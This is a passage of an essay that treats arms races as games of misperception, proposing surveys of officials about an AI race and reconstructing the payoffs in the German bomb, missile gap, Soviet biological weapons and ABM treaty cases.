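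It is also disputed whether the two sides were reacting to each other at all. *The "Action Reaction" Arms Race Narrative*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, argues that popular commentary repeats the action-reaction account with little attention to the history. NIPP is replying to critics of American nuclear modernisation, who have used the account since the early 1960s to argue for restraint. If each country built weapons mostly for its own reasons, correcting its misperceptions of the other would have changed little. That would weaken both the perceptual dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma as explanations, though a programme with domestic causes can still frighten a rival.

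The evidence makes a perceptual dilemma plausible for part of the Cold War but does not establish it. The evidence that each side believed the other wanted to arm alone seems fairly good, since Americans, the Soviet stand-ins and many Australians all attributed that wish to at least one superpower. The claim that each side preferred mutual disarmament rests on what people said about themselves, and the American archives contradict it for 1955.

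### What to ask officials about AI

A survey of American and Chinese officials could avoid some of these problems. Halevy and colleagues' two questions about best and worst outcomes would be a good start because they are short and already distinguish most of the games. The table puts the possible answers in terms of an AI race.

| Best outcome | Worst outcome | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | Restraining alone | Stag hunt |
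| Both restrain | Both race | Shared suicide |
| Racing alone | Both race | Chicken |
| Racing alone | Restraining alone | Prisoner's dilemma or deadlock |

The last row is the weak point because it contains two games. To separate them, the survey has to ask directly whether a joint halt would be better than a joint race, since people may not think of deadlock unprompted. In *Mind Games*, a set of seven studies, more than 70 per cent of people who drew a conflict as a payoff table produced one of four games out of 576 possible ones. Deadlock was not among the four, which were the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken, the stag hunt and a game in which competing serves mainly to get ahead of the other player.

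Each official should then fill in the same table a second time for the rival, and a third time for what the rival believes about the official's own country. A researcher can't detect a perceptual dilemma without the rival's table. With all three tables from both sides, the researcher could distinguish two states that misjudge each other from two that really disagree about the danger.

The questions would need to define restraint, since a complete stop can lead to a different game from a slower programme with full precautions. They would also have to describe the system by what it can do, because Washington now calls any AI "super intelligence". *Subjective Game Structures* lets participants name the available moves themselves. That would help with AI, because an official may be considering sabotage or export controls when the researcher has listed only racing and restraint. Participants also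 repeat the task, to check that each person's table has the same strategic properties each time.

Flattering answers are harder to deal with. Anonymity would help, and so would asking about specific trade-offs, such as how many months of a national lead the official would give up for a halt that inspectors could verify. Beliefs about the rival are easier to check. If both countries took part, researchers could compare each official's guesses with the other side's answers and reward accuracy. They should also report ministries separately, since an average of the State Department's and the Pentagon's views in 1954 would have misrepresented both.

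No survey of this kind seems to exist for AI, but legislators do answer detailed questions about catastrophic risks. The studies in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) included British members of parliament, who considered threats from a state that had automated its nuclear weapons. The paper suggests, as one explanation for their answers, that the MPs were thinking about how to justify to the public a decision to back down. Officials surveyed about AI could likewise report what they could defend at home instead of what they want.

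Most existing polls survey the public, and their questions don't show which game respondents think the rival states are playing. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports a Politico poll from September in which 63 per cent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. That question compares racing with unilateral restraint but leaves out a joint halt, so someone who sees a stag hunt and someone who sees a deadlock could both say no.

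Asking people whether they agree with separate statements doesn't produce a ranking either. In a survey experiment on an AI arms race, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* asked Americans whether their country should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China. Most groups agreed with both to a similar extent. Only one of the messages tested made much difference. It lowered agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, and people who read it were more likely to see the two policies as alternatives. Many people seem to want to both race and cooperate until something forces them to choose.

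The nearest Chinese equivalent of Plous's stand-ins may be students at the two universities that train much of the country's elite. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. Eighty per cent thought AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5 per cent disagreed. A planner in Washington can learn something from this about how the danger looks from Beijing, or at least how it looked before the warnings of 2026. But the answers don't show whether the students want China to race, since an optimist might still want both countries to hold back from superintelligence and a frightened student might want China to reach it first.

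American legislators have given scattered hints of their own payoff tables. At a hearing in June 2026, members of both parties supported keeping the American lead, according to *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026). In November, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026) quoted James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, as saying that the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue AI agents hacking its systems "any more than we do". Walkinshaw was describing the rival's payoffs, which polls leave out. A survey could show how many of his colleagues agree, and whether officials in Beijing would say the same about Washington.

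## Three cases in which a rival's aims were misread

In each of the three cases below, one state misjudged what another wanted from a new weapon. Historians can sometimes reconstruct a state's payoffs from captured papers, declassified estimates and memoirs, and the tables here are reconstructions of that kind. As before, 3 marks a state's favourite outcome and 0 its least favourite.

### The German atomic bomb, 1939 to 1945

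German scientists were the first to split the uranium atom, at the end of 1938, and physicists who had fled from Hitler feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. One of them, Leo Szilard, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter of warning to President Roosevelt in August 1939. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the leaders of the Manhattan Project later still feared that Germany would succeed, because the Nobel laureate Werner Heisenberg was working for Germany. They worried that Germany was as much as two years ahead. Unless they had positive knowledge to the contrary, they assumed that Germany's best scientists had the whole of German industry behind them, according to the museum.

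That assumption was hard to test. Intelligence about German research came in fragments from many sources, as Preston (2017) describes. The Manhattan Project was also so secret that its leaders told military intelligence nothing about atomic energy, and the officers who should have been looking for a German bomb did not know what one would look like.

The Germans considered a large atomic bomb programme in 1942 and decided against it. *Are you really in a race?*, an online essay on mistaken arms races, gives three reasons. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and his physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. Other weapons needed the materials and workers. And Heisenberg could not guarantee that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, which Arthur Compton had also feared.

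The Allied number comes first in this table.

| Outcome | As the Allies saw it | As Germany saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only the Allies build | 2, 0 | 0, 3 |
| Only Germany builds | 0, 3 | 3, 0 |
| Both build | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The Allies believed Germany would build a bomb regardless of what they did, so they built one too. Germany believed nobody could finish a bomb before the war ended. On that view, a bomb project would only use up steel and physicists, so Germany would benefit if a rival started one. Germany therefore had little reason to find out what the Allies were doing, because the answer would not have changed its own decision.

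It is unclear how much Germany found out. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, found hardly anything in print on the question. He warns that the lack of a German bomb is weak evidence of ignorance, since the Germans might have had reports and not believed them. But ten German scientists whom the British held and secretly recorded at Farm Hall, a country house, were astonished by the news of Hiroshima, so they, at least, had not expected an Allied bomb.

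Historians agree that Germany never built an industrial programme but disagree about Heisenberg's part in that. Thomas Powers argued in 1993 that Heisenberg had quietly discouraged the project. Mark Walker and others see no need to explain the decision by sabotage, since officials had sound economic reasons to turn the project down. The German estimate of three to four years from June 1942 was also quite good. It gave a date between the summers of 1945 and 1946, and the Americans tested their first bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

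The Manhattan Project cost the United States about 0.4 per cent of its national income in the peak year. According to *Are you really in a race?*, the greater harm was that nuclear weapons arrived perhaps a decade early, while Stalin was still alive and agreement on international control was hardly possible. The Soviet Union then caught up in four years with the help of spies inside the project. The figure of a decade is a guess. British scientists had concluded by 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and after the war some government would surely have tried to build one. But it is hard to believe that any would have spent so much so quickly without the fear of Hitler.

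The Alsos mission ended the mistake. It was a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for German research, and in November 1944 it captured papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* reports that he later called the evidence irrefutable and pointed out that it came eight months before the first American test.

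Accounts differ on when the Allies as a whole knew this. Houghton, in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, also dates the discovery to 1944, but Preston thinks the Allies remained unsure until shortly before Germany surrendered. Both could be right, because a physicist reading his colleagues' letters could see that they were far behind, while a general had to consider that a second team might be working elsewhere.

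Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb. He seems to have been the only scientist who left for that reason, and work on the American bomb continued. He later recalled that some colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would save lives in the war with Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. In July 1945, 70 scientists signed a petition by Szilard asking that the United States use the bomb only after Japan had refused to surrender.

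Their choices are evidence about the Allied column. Once Germany has dropped out, only the first two rows are left. Someone who ranks "neither builds" above "only the Allies build" should stop, as Rotblat did. A government that carries on either ranks them the other way round or is thinking about another opponent. Japan was one such opponent, and the Soviet Union was becoming another. The Alsos team itself treated the Soviet Union as an opponent soon after the fighting stopped, when it entered a German town the night before Soviet troops were due and removed a good part of the world's radium.

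### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. In November, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they rushed.

Fred Kaplan writes, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, that Air Force analysts believed Moscow wanted to be able to destroy American bases and cities in a single attack. They calculated that this would take about 500 long-range bombers. When 28 bombers flew over an air show in July 1955, the analysts took it as confirmation. CIA economists then studied the aircraft's tail numbers. They found numbers ending in 20 to 24 and 30 to 34 but none ending in 25 to 29, so the factory was making bombers in batches of five instead of ten. The forecast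 for bombers collapsed just as Sputnik went up. According to Kaplan, the Air Force then forecast 500 Soviet ICBMs instead.

The State Department's 1958 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, repeated the figure for 1961 or 1962. In a footnote, the analysts explained that they had chosen it arbitrarily to illustrate what Soviet industry could produce. They also admitted they had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to produce or deploy ICBMs. In the State Department's later *National Intelligence Estimate*, the analysts considered it a crucial question whether Soviet leaders thought they could gain enough of an advantage in 1961 to impose their will on the United States.

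The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, knew how few missiles he had and encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and some CIA analysts believed him. In the table, "rushing" means building a large force as fast as possible, and the American number comes first.

| Outcome | As Washington saw it | As Moscow saw it |
|---|---|---|
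| Neither rushes | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Only the United States rushes | 2, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Only the Soviet Union rushes | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Both rush | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Washington's column is the same as the Allied column in the previous case. In Moscow's column, the first Soviet ICBM is too clumsy to be worth building in large numbers, so holding back is better whatever the Americans do, and boasting brings the prestige of a large force without the expense. This account is weakest where it assumes that Khrushchev expected the Americans to be impressed and do nothing. If he did, he too misread his rival, and as badly, because anyone in Washington who believed his boasts had a reason to rush.

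The next table compares the American forecasts with the actual number of Soviet launchers, which CIA historians later worked out from an analysis of the whole Soviet programme.

| Date | Agencies' forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast, February 1960 | Agencies' forecast, June 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 4 |
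| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 91 |

(*Are you really in a race?*, following the former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg, has the June 1961 estimate reporting exactly four Soviet missiles. The agencies were still a long way from that figure in June.)

Kaplan and the Birds suspect that self-interest inflated the forecasts, because a large Soviet force justified a large American one. The highest forecasts came from the Air Force, which would have owned most of the American missiles. Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961, says in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force misread sparse data without meaning to mislead anyone. Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because the CIA had no missile force to justify, and the joint forecast for mid-1961 was still 35 to 50 times too high. Even the CIA's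 sceptics about bombers had never doubted that Moscow wanted a force big enough to destroy its enemy.

The United States meanwhile started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. By 1961 it had about 40 operational ICBMs, ten for every Soviet one. *Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, September 1967) listed 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers, 656 launchers on Polaris submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and McNamara estimated that 400 would be enough to destroy half of Soviet industry.

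Accounts differ on how much of this was due to the mistake. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, McNamara said that planners had estimated what the Soviet Union could build in seven years and decided that they needed a thousand missiles to match it. The Soviet Union built fewer, and the American surplus then drove it into a massive build-up. Arms Control Wonk (2011) quotes McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, as saying that McNamara picked a number that Congress would find large enough, and could not have shown that strategy required it. If Bundy was right, better intelligence might not have changed the total much.

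*Are you really in a race?* also describes diplomatic harm. On 21 October 1961 the American official Roswell Gilpatric revealed in a speech that Washington knew the missile gap did not exist, which humiliated Khrushchev during a Party congress. The largest nuclear test in history followed nine days later. The essay treats it as part of the Soviet response, though Khrushchev had announced the test on 17 October, before the speech. The speech may still have hardened Soviet views of Kennedy in the year before the Cuban missile crisis.

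The mistake lasted so long because analysts had to prove a negative. In 1960 they reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the known test range. They calculated that a programme of 500 missiles might need up to half a million construction workers, and nobody had seen such a workforce. The Air Force replied that American spy planes had not yet photographed most of the Soviet Union. Then, in May 1960, the Soviets shot down one of those planes, and the flights over their territory stopped.

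Satellites settled the matter. The first successful mission of the CORONA programme, in August 1960, brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 spy-plane flights. In spring 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told his American and British handlers that the gap was a hoax. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) records that by September the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. They forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, and the actual figure was 91. They also correctly attributed the low number to a Soviet decision in about 1958 to wait for a better missile. The Air Force still dissented and put the mid-1961 figure at about 50.

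The new pictures changed the count more than they changed opinions about what Moscow wanted. In the September estimate, the agencies repeated their belief that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable. Ellsberg concluded from the new count that the Soviet Union was not bent on world conquest, because such a state would not have passed up its only chance of a disarming first strike. He may have gone too far, since the Soviet Union had spent heavily on missiles, though mostly on ones that could not reach America. It had set up 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe.

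### Biological weapons after 1969

The United States began its biological weapons programme in 1943 and turned seven agents, including anthrax, into weapons. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Nixon's advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, were hard to control in battle, and might give poor countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale. On that view, the United States was better off without them even if the Soviet Union kept its own.

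Both states signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections.

Soviet scientists later said they had never believed Nixon. Kanatjan Alibekov, who became second in command of the main Soviet programme, wrote in his memoirs that he and his colleagues thought the renunciation was a trick. *Are you really in a race?* at least partly accepts this explanation. On its account, the Soviet Union thought the Americans were ahead in genetics, assumed they would cheat, and cheated in response.

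Whether that is true makes a difference to the Soviet table, so there are two versions of it here. The American number comes first.

| Outcome | As Washington saw it | Moscow, if it disbelieved Nixon | Moscow, if it simply wanted the weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither arms | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Only the United States arms | 2, 1 | 3, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the Soviet Union arms | 1, 2 | 0, 2 | 1, 3 |
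| Both arm | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

If the Soviet Union doesn't believe Nixon, it arms because it expects the Americans to arm, and it would stop if it learned that their renunciation was real. In the last column, it believes Nixon and arms anyway, because it most wants to be armed while the Americans are not. A spy who counted Soviet laboratories could not have told the two cases apart.

The records are much poorer than for the missile gap. Russia has kept its military archives on the subject closed, so historians rely on defectors, memoirs and a few private collections of Party papers. These sources still establish that in April 1974, two years after signing the treaty, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network that eventually employed 30,000 to 40,000 people and engineered microbes to resist antibiotics. They also show that the effort began before Nixon's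 announcement, since Soviet planners had already hidden reserve weapons plants inside civilian factories in the 1950s.

Four explanations compete, and none excludes the others.

The most direct testimony supports the explanation that Soviet leaders did not believe the United States had given up biological weapons, and there were honest grounds for doubt. The United States kept its defensive research, which looks much like weapons research from outside, and a Senate committee revealed in 1975 that the CIA had kept a small stock of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order. But a participant in a banned programme would want to have believed that the other side was cheating. Alibekov also joined only after the leaders had made their decision, so his memory is weak evidence of their reasons.

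American deception might have caused the disbelief. Raymond Garthoff, a diplomat turned historian, argued in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to persuade Soviet intelligence that a secret American biological programme continued. The FBI certainly ran a similar operation over nerve gas, in which an American sergeant passed false papers to Soviet officers. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who published the fullest history of the Soviet programme in 2012, examine the alleged biological operation at length. No known Soviet document shows that these reports reached decision-makers and changed their minds. If Garthoff is right, Washington misled Moscow about its own payoffs when it most needed to be believed.

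Institutional interest best explains the timing. Soviet genetics was recovering from decades of political persecution, and its leading scientists needed money. Igor Domaradskij, a plague specialist who helped run the programme, recalled that the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, had joined a few colleagues in persuading the leadership that the new molecular biology would produce new weapons. The army had its own laboratories to protect. Both groups benefited from the belief that there was an American programme, whether or not there was one.

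The last possibility is that Soviet leaders preferred to have the weapons whatever the Americans did. The programme's size supports this, as does its growth over nearly two decades in which no American programme appeared. But a planner who assumed the worst about a hidden American effort would also have built on a large scale.

Institutional interest seems the best supported of the four explanations. The argument that Nixon could not be believed seems to have made the programme easy to defend in Moscow, but nobody has yet shown that the leaders would have closed it if they had believed him.

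The Soviet biological weapons programme killed the country's own citizens when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979. At least 66 people died, and the government blamed bad meat. The programme also weakened the Biological Weapons Convention, because the treaty's first big test showed that a state could sign it and still build the largest biological weapons programme in history.

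Washington had made the opposite mistake of underestimating the Soviet programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme ten times larger than Western agencies had suspected. Alibekov confirmed his account after leaving for the United States in 1992. The Soviet mistake, if it was one, was nearly put to a fair test in December 1991, when Alibekov visited four American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no weapons work. If the Soviet Union belonged in the "disbelieved Nixon" column, it should then have stopped its programme, but it dissolved that month. President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in April 1992. By then he was under heavy American and British pressure and his government had little money, so we can't tell from his order which column was right. American officials still accuse Russia of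 keeping an offensive programme.

### Capability, intention and valuation

A state can misjudge what its rival can build, what the rival plans to build, or how much the rival values the weapon. The table sorts the errors in the three cases by type. The row on biological weapons shows the Soviet view of the United States, assuming the Soviet disbelief was real.

| Case | Capability | Intention | Valuation |
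|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | Overrated | Wrong: no industrial programme | Wrong: Germany thought it would come too late |
| Missile gap | Probably about right | Wrong: a small first force | Wrong: Moscow thought its first ICBM too clumsy |
| Biological weapons | Right | Wrong: the programme had closed | Wrong: Washington thought germs added little |

In all three cases, the state that misread its rival seems to have assumed that the rival valued the weapon the same way it did. Allied physicists thought an atomic bomb would decide the war, and could not imagine that Speer would rather have tanks. A similar mistake in the AI model by Roussel and colleagues would be to assume that a rival has the same W and C as one's own state.

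Analysts who know little about a rival's plans will fall back on what it could do, and so confuse capability with intention. In January 1960, U.S. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that forecasts of Soviet missile numbers had fallen because the agencies now estimated what Moscow intended to build rather than what it could build. The Senate committees, led by Lyndon Johnson, demanded to know why the basis for the estimates had changed, and by how much. Their suspicion was reasonable, since a state can change its intentions much faster than it can change its capacity to build missiles. The lower forecast was still far too high, but it was closer to the truth than the earlier ones.

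In his 1967 speech, McNamara took the senators' side. He believed the Soviet Union was not seeking the ability to disarm the United States in a first strike, but called the question "in a sense" irrelevant because he would plan for the worst plausible case anyway. A government that plans this way is safe from being surprised by a rival more aggressive than it expected. But it also builds the same force against a frightened rival as against an aggressive one, which can start the kind of spiral Jervis described.

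Correcting a mistake about a rival's aims takes different evidence from correcting one about its capabilities. Satellites corrected the count of Soviet launchers within about a year, but they could not have shown that Germany thought the bomb would come too late, or that Nixon's advisers thought anthrax was nearly useless. For AI, a count of chips and data centres is evidence of capability. *Are you really in a race?* warns that the United States could begin a sprint to AGI out of fear of a Chinese project that does not exist, and it advises experts to make sure that they are in a race before they join one. To do that, they need some knowledge of what Chinese leaders think superintelligence would be worth, and those leaders' views may change. Soviet leaders wanted few ICBMs in 1958 but were building them in large numbers within a decade.

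### The mistakes that people remember

These cases are famous because they ended in surprise, so they can't show how often states misread each other. When an agency correctly judges whether a rival is racing, there is seldom a scandal or an inquiry, and historians have less reason to write about it. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that both sides correctly understood the race to build Dreadnought battleships before 1914. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission. He correctly concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and told Stalin.

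States also make the opposite mistake. Houghton describes how American agencies, scientists and political leaders expected a Soviet atomic bomb in 1953 at the earliest. The Soviets tested one in 1949, only five years after the same intelligence services had correctly judged that Germany would not have one in time. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1974 that, after the embarrassment of the missile gap, American forecasts repeatedly underestimated Soviet missile deployments during the 1960s. From his examples alone, a reader might conclude that states are too slow to see a race.

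Some errors never come to light, because two states can act on self-confirming beliefs for decades and never open their archives. A fairer test would take every forecast that one state made of a rival's weapons over some period, including the unremarkable ones, and compare them with what the rival built. Declassified American estimates would make this possible for Soviet missiles. No comparable record exists of Soviet forecasts of American missiles, so even that test would cover only one of the two perceived games.

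## How Washington and Moscow came to see the same nuclear danger

After years of misreading each other, the United States and the Soviet Union came to agree about the danger of missile defence between 1967 and 1972, and about the risk of nuclear war between 1983 and 1987. Both periods ended in a treaty, but a treaty doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. Leaders may sign because they see the danger or their rival differently, or because the payoffs have changed while their opinions have not.

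### The lunch at Glassboro

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) is an interceptor that destroys an incoming missile in flight. By 1967 the Soviet Union was building a ring of them around Moscow, and American generals wanted a system too. McNamara, who was still defense secretary, opposed defending American cities against Soviet missiles. If one side protects its cities, he argued, the other can no longer be sure of retaliating, so it adds missiles until it can overwhelm the defense. Missiles cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them, so both sides end up spending more money and facing more warheads, while remaining as exposed as before.

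Other critics added that defences make a crisis more dangerous. A defence that would fail against a full attack might still stop the weakened retaliation of a country that had just been hit, so each side has a reason to strike first.

President Lyndon Johnson took McNamara to his meeting with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* summarises the talks. Over lunch McNamara urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin answered that offensive weapons were the real problem, and said he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called them cheaper than defensive ones. A photo caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused" by McNamara's lesson.

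Kosygin seems to have understood the argument. He had discussed ABMs with the British in London that February, and the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) preserves notes from the British record. He said he "fully understood" that one side's defences would stimulate the other to build new offensive weapons, and that he did not want to develop ABM systems because they were very costly. But he rejected a ban on defences alone. He said the money saved would go into offensive weapons, and asked what kind of philosophy was concerned with "killing people in the cheapest possible way".

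The United States still had many more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union. A ban on defences alone would have preserved that lead and left Soviet cities exposed to it, so Kosygin had reason to prefer that both sides build defences, as in a deadlock game. He told McNamara he would agree if the talks covered offence and defence together. McNamara replied that this was what he meant, and Johnson repeated it in the afternoon. Two days later Kosygin still complained that the Americans wanted to discuss only weapons, and said that the war in Vietnam had to come first. The two sides agreed more on how defences would affect the arms race than on what the Americans were offering.

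### The scientists' meetings

Soviet scientists had heard the American argument three years earlier. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought together senior scientists from both blocs and from non-aligned countries to confront the nuclear danger (Kraft and Sachse 2020). A smaller American-Soviet study group met alongside them. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, the biochemist Paul Doty led the American side, the Ford Foundation paid for it, and the first joint meeting was held off the record in June 1964.

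Before the group met again in Moscow at the end of December 1967, Doty's team met American officials in Washington. According to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), almost all of the "Russian studies group" there thought the most useful result of the scientists' trip would be to bring the Soviet government to official talks.

The minutes, in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967), show both sides changing their positions. Mikhail Millionshchikov, the physicist who led the Soviet group, recalled hearing the American engineer Jack Ruina propose a ban on defences in 1964. The Soviet scientists had opposed the idea and had not thought it worth analysing. They could not have put it to a public that remembered the destruction of the Second World War. Now Millionshchikov was pleased because he thought the Americans had become willing to discuss offence and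 defence together.

Some of his colleagues still had doubts. Alexander Shchukin repeated that improving defences was perfectly moral. Anatoly Blagonravov thought engineers would go on making missiles more accurate whatever the other side did about defence, though he conceded that defences could affect how many missiles a country built. George Rathjens, an American, then said the United States was already putting several warheads on each of its new missiles in response to Soviet defences, though this was perhaps an overreaction. Ruina added that such missiles might look to the other side like preparation for a first strike.

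The two groups also disagreed about trust. Millionshchikov could not imagine an agreement without confidence between the governments, which was scarce during the Vietnam War. Jerome Wiesner, formerly President Kennedy's science adviser, replied that it would be irresponsible to rest security on trust alone, and that they had to ask how a system of limits would work without trust.

### Adler's community of experts

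Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, argues that these scientists played a large part in what followed. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so leaders could not learn from experience what would start one or how it would go. They had to rely on theories, which a small group of American experts supplied. Adler calls such a group an epistemic community, meaning a network of specialists who share beliefs about how something works and what governments should do.

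In Adler's account, the experts first worked out the idea at home, and the American government then adopted it as the basis for negotiation. The experts also helped plan bargaining positions, proposed ways to check compliance, suggested rules for reviewing a treaty and withdrawing from it, and carried the ideas to the Soviet Union. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) shows that they had access to top officials. It lists Wiesner and several other current and former science advisers as attending with McNamara and the military chiefs to discuss ABMs.

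The Soviet half of this account is harder to establish. Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that Pugwash scientists changed Soviet policy. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* tests that argument step by step. The evidence for the first step is strong. Two Americans who met the head of the Soviet delegation in January 1964 and again later that year reported that he was deeply sceptical at first and more sympathetic the second time. The scientists also had personal access to Soviet leaders, and officials followed the meetings closely. But there is very little evidence of what the scientists told the leaders, or of whether it determined any decisions.

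People who took part in these exchanges tend to be more confident that they influenced governments. Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics*, by an American physicist with Soviet contacts, credits Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of Soviet fusion research, with helping to change their government's mind. In 1972 Millionshchikov listed the ABM treaty among the agreements that had drawn on Pugwash proposals, according to Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb*. They may be right, but scientists, like anyone else, have a motive to believe that leaders listened to them.

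The private meetings had at least a direct link to the official ones. Shchukin later joined the Soviet delegation that negotiated the treaty. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, was among the Americans in Moscow that December and became national security adviser in 1969.

### How Washington came to sign

McNamara made the same case to the public on 18 September 1967, in a speech to newspaper editors in San Francisco, but he also announced that the United States would build a thin defence aimed at China. *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), the text of an American broadcast from 1968, nevertheless credits him with the Soviet decision that year to discuss limits. Soviet troops then invaded Czechoslovakia just before formal talks were to be announced, as the State Department recounts, and the talks did not begin until November 1969.

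By then Richard Nixon was president, and his advisers did not share McNamara's view. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) traces the change through declassified papers. In May 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that an ABM ban was "probably not in our interest" because it would make Soviet retaliation more effective, and a president who expected worse retaliation might lose his nerve in a crisis. McNamara had wanted each side to be sure it could retaliate, but Kissinger counted that as a drawback.

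Nixon and Kissinger wanted a limited ABM system called Safeguard, partly to protect American missile silos and partly for use in bargaining. They also misjudged their rival. When the chief Soviet negotiator called ABM systems destabilising, Kissinger advised that Moscow most likely still wanted a limited defence against third countries, and Nixon wrote in the margin, "This is what they will insist on." In April 1970 the Americans offered to let each side defend only its capital. Burr suspects that they expected a refusal, which would have helped them get Congress to fund Safeguard. The Soviet delegation showed interest instead, and Nixon's staff worried that Congress would find out.

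Congress was already reluctant to fund a missile defence, and Safeguard had survived in the Senate in August 1969 only because the vice-president broke a tie. If Congress will not fund a defence, either neither side builds one or only the Soviet Union does. An American president has good reason to prefer the first outcome, whatever he thinks of McNamara's theory. In Burr's judgement, the pressure for a strict limit had become irresistible by the middle of 1971.

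The treaty of May 1972 banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each side two sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field. In 1974 the two sides cut this to one site each. Kissinger told members of Congress in June 1972 that limits on defence would reduce the incentive to deploy more offensive missiles, as McNamara had long argued.

This indirectly supports Adler. Senators doubted Safeguard because of its technical problems and because they feared an arms race, and scientists had been raising both concerns in public. The experts may have influenced the treaty more through the Senate than through the Politburo.

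### Did Moscow accept mutual vulnerability?

Colin Gray, a strategist who opposed the treaty, thought the Soviet government had signed for quite different reasons. In *Understanding the Arms Race*, Gray (1982) argues that the treaty ended a competition in which the Soviet Union was nearly ten years behind. Soviet planners were probably less sure than American professors that Soviet missiles could get through Safeguard. In Gray's view, they never accepted that both populations should remain exposed, and they continued to prepare to survive a nuclear war.

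The table shows how Moscow might have ranked the outcomes in 1967 and 1972. Building here means building a nationwide defence.

| Outcome | 1967, if limits covered defence alone | 1972, if its own defence seemed futile | 1972, if its own defence still seemed worth having |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Only the United States builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the Soviet Union builds | 3 | 2 | 3 |
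| Both build | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The three games are a deadlock, a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. In 1972, Moscow could have been playing either of the last two. In both, it would have preferred neither side building missile defenses to both building them, so a treaty would have appealed to it. Satellites could check for large radars and launch sites, so Moscow could have expected the Americans to comply in either game. Its signature therefore cannot show which game it was playing.

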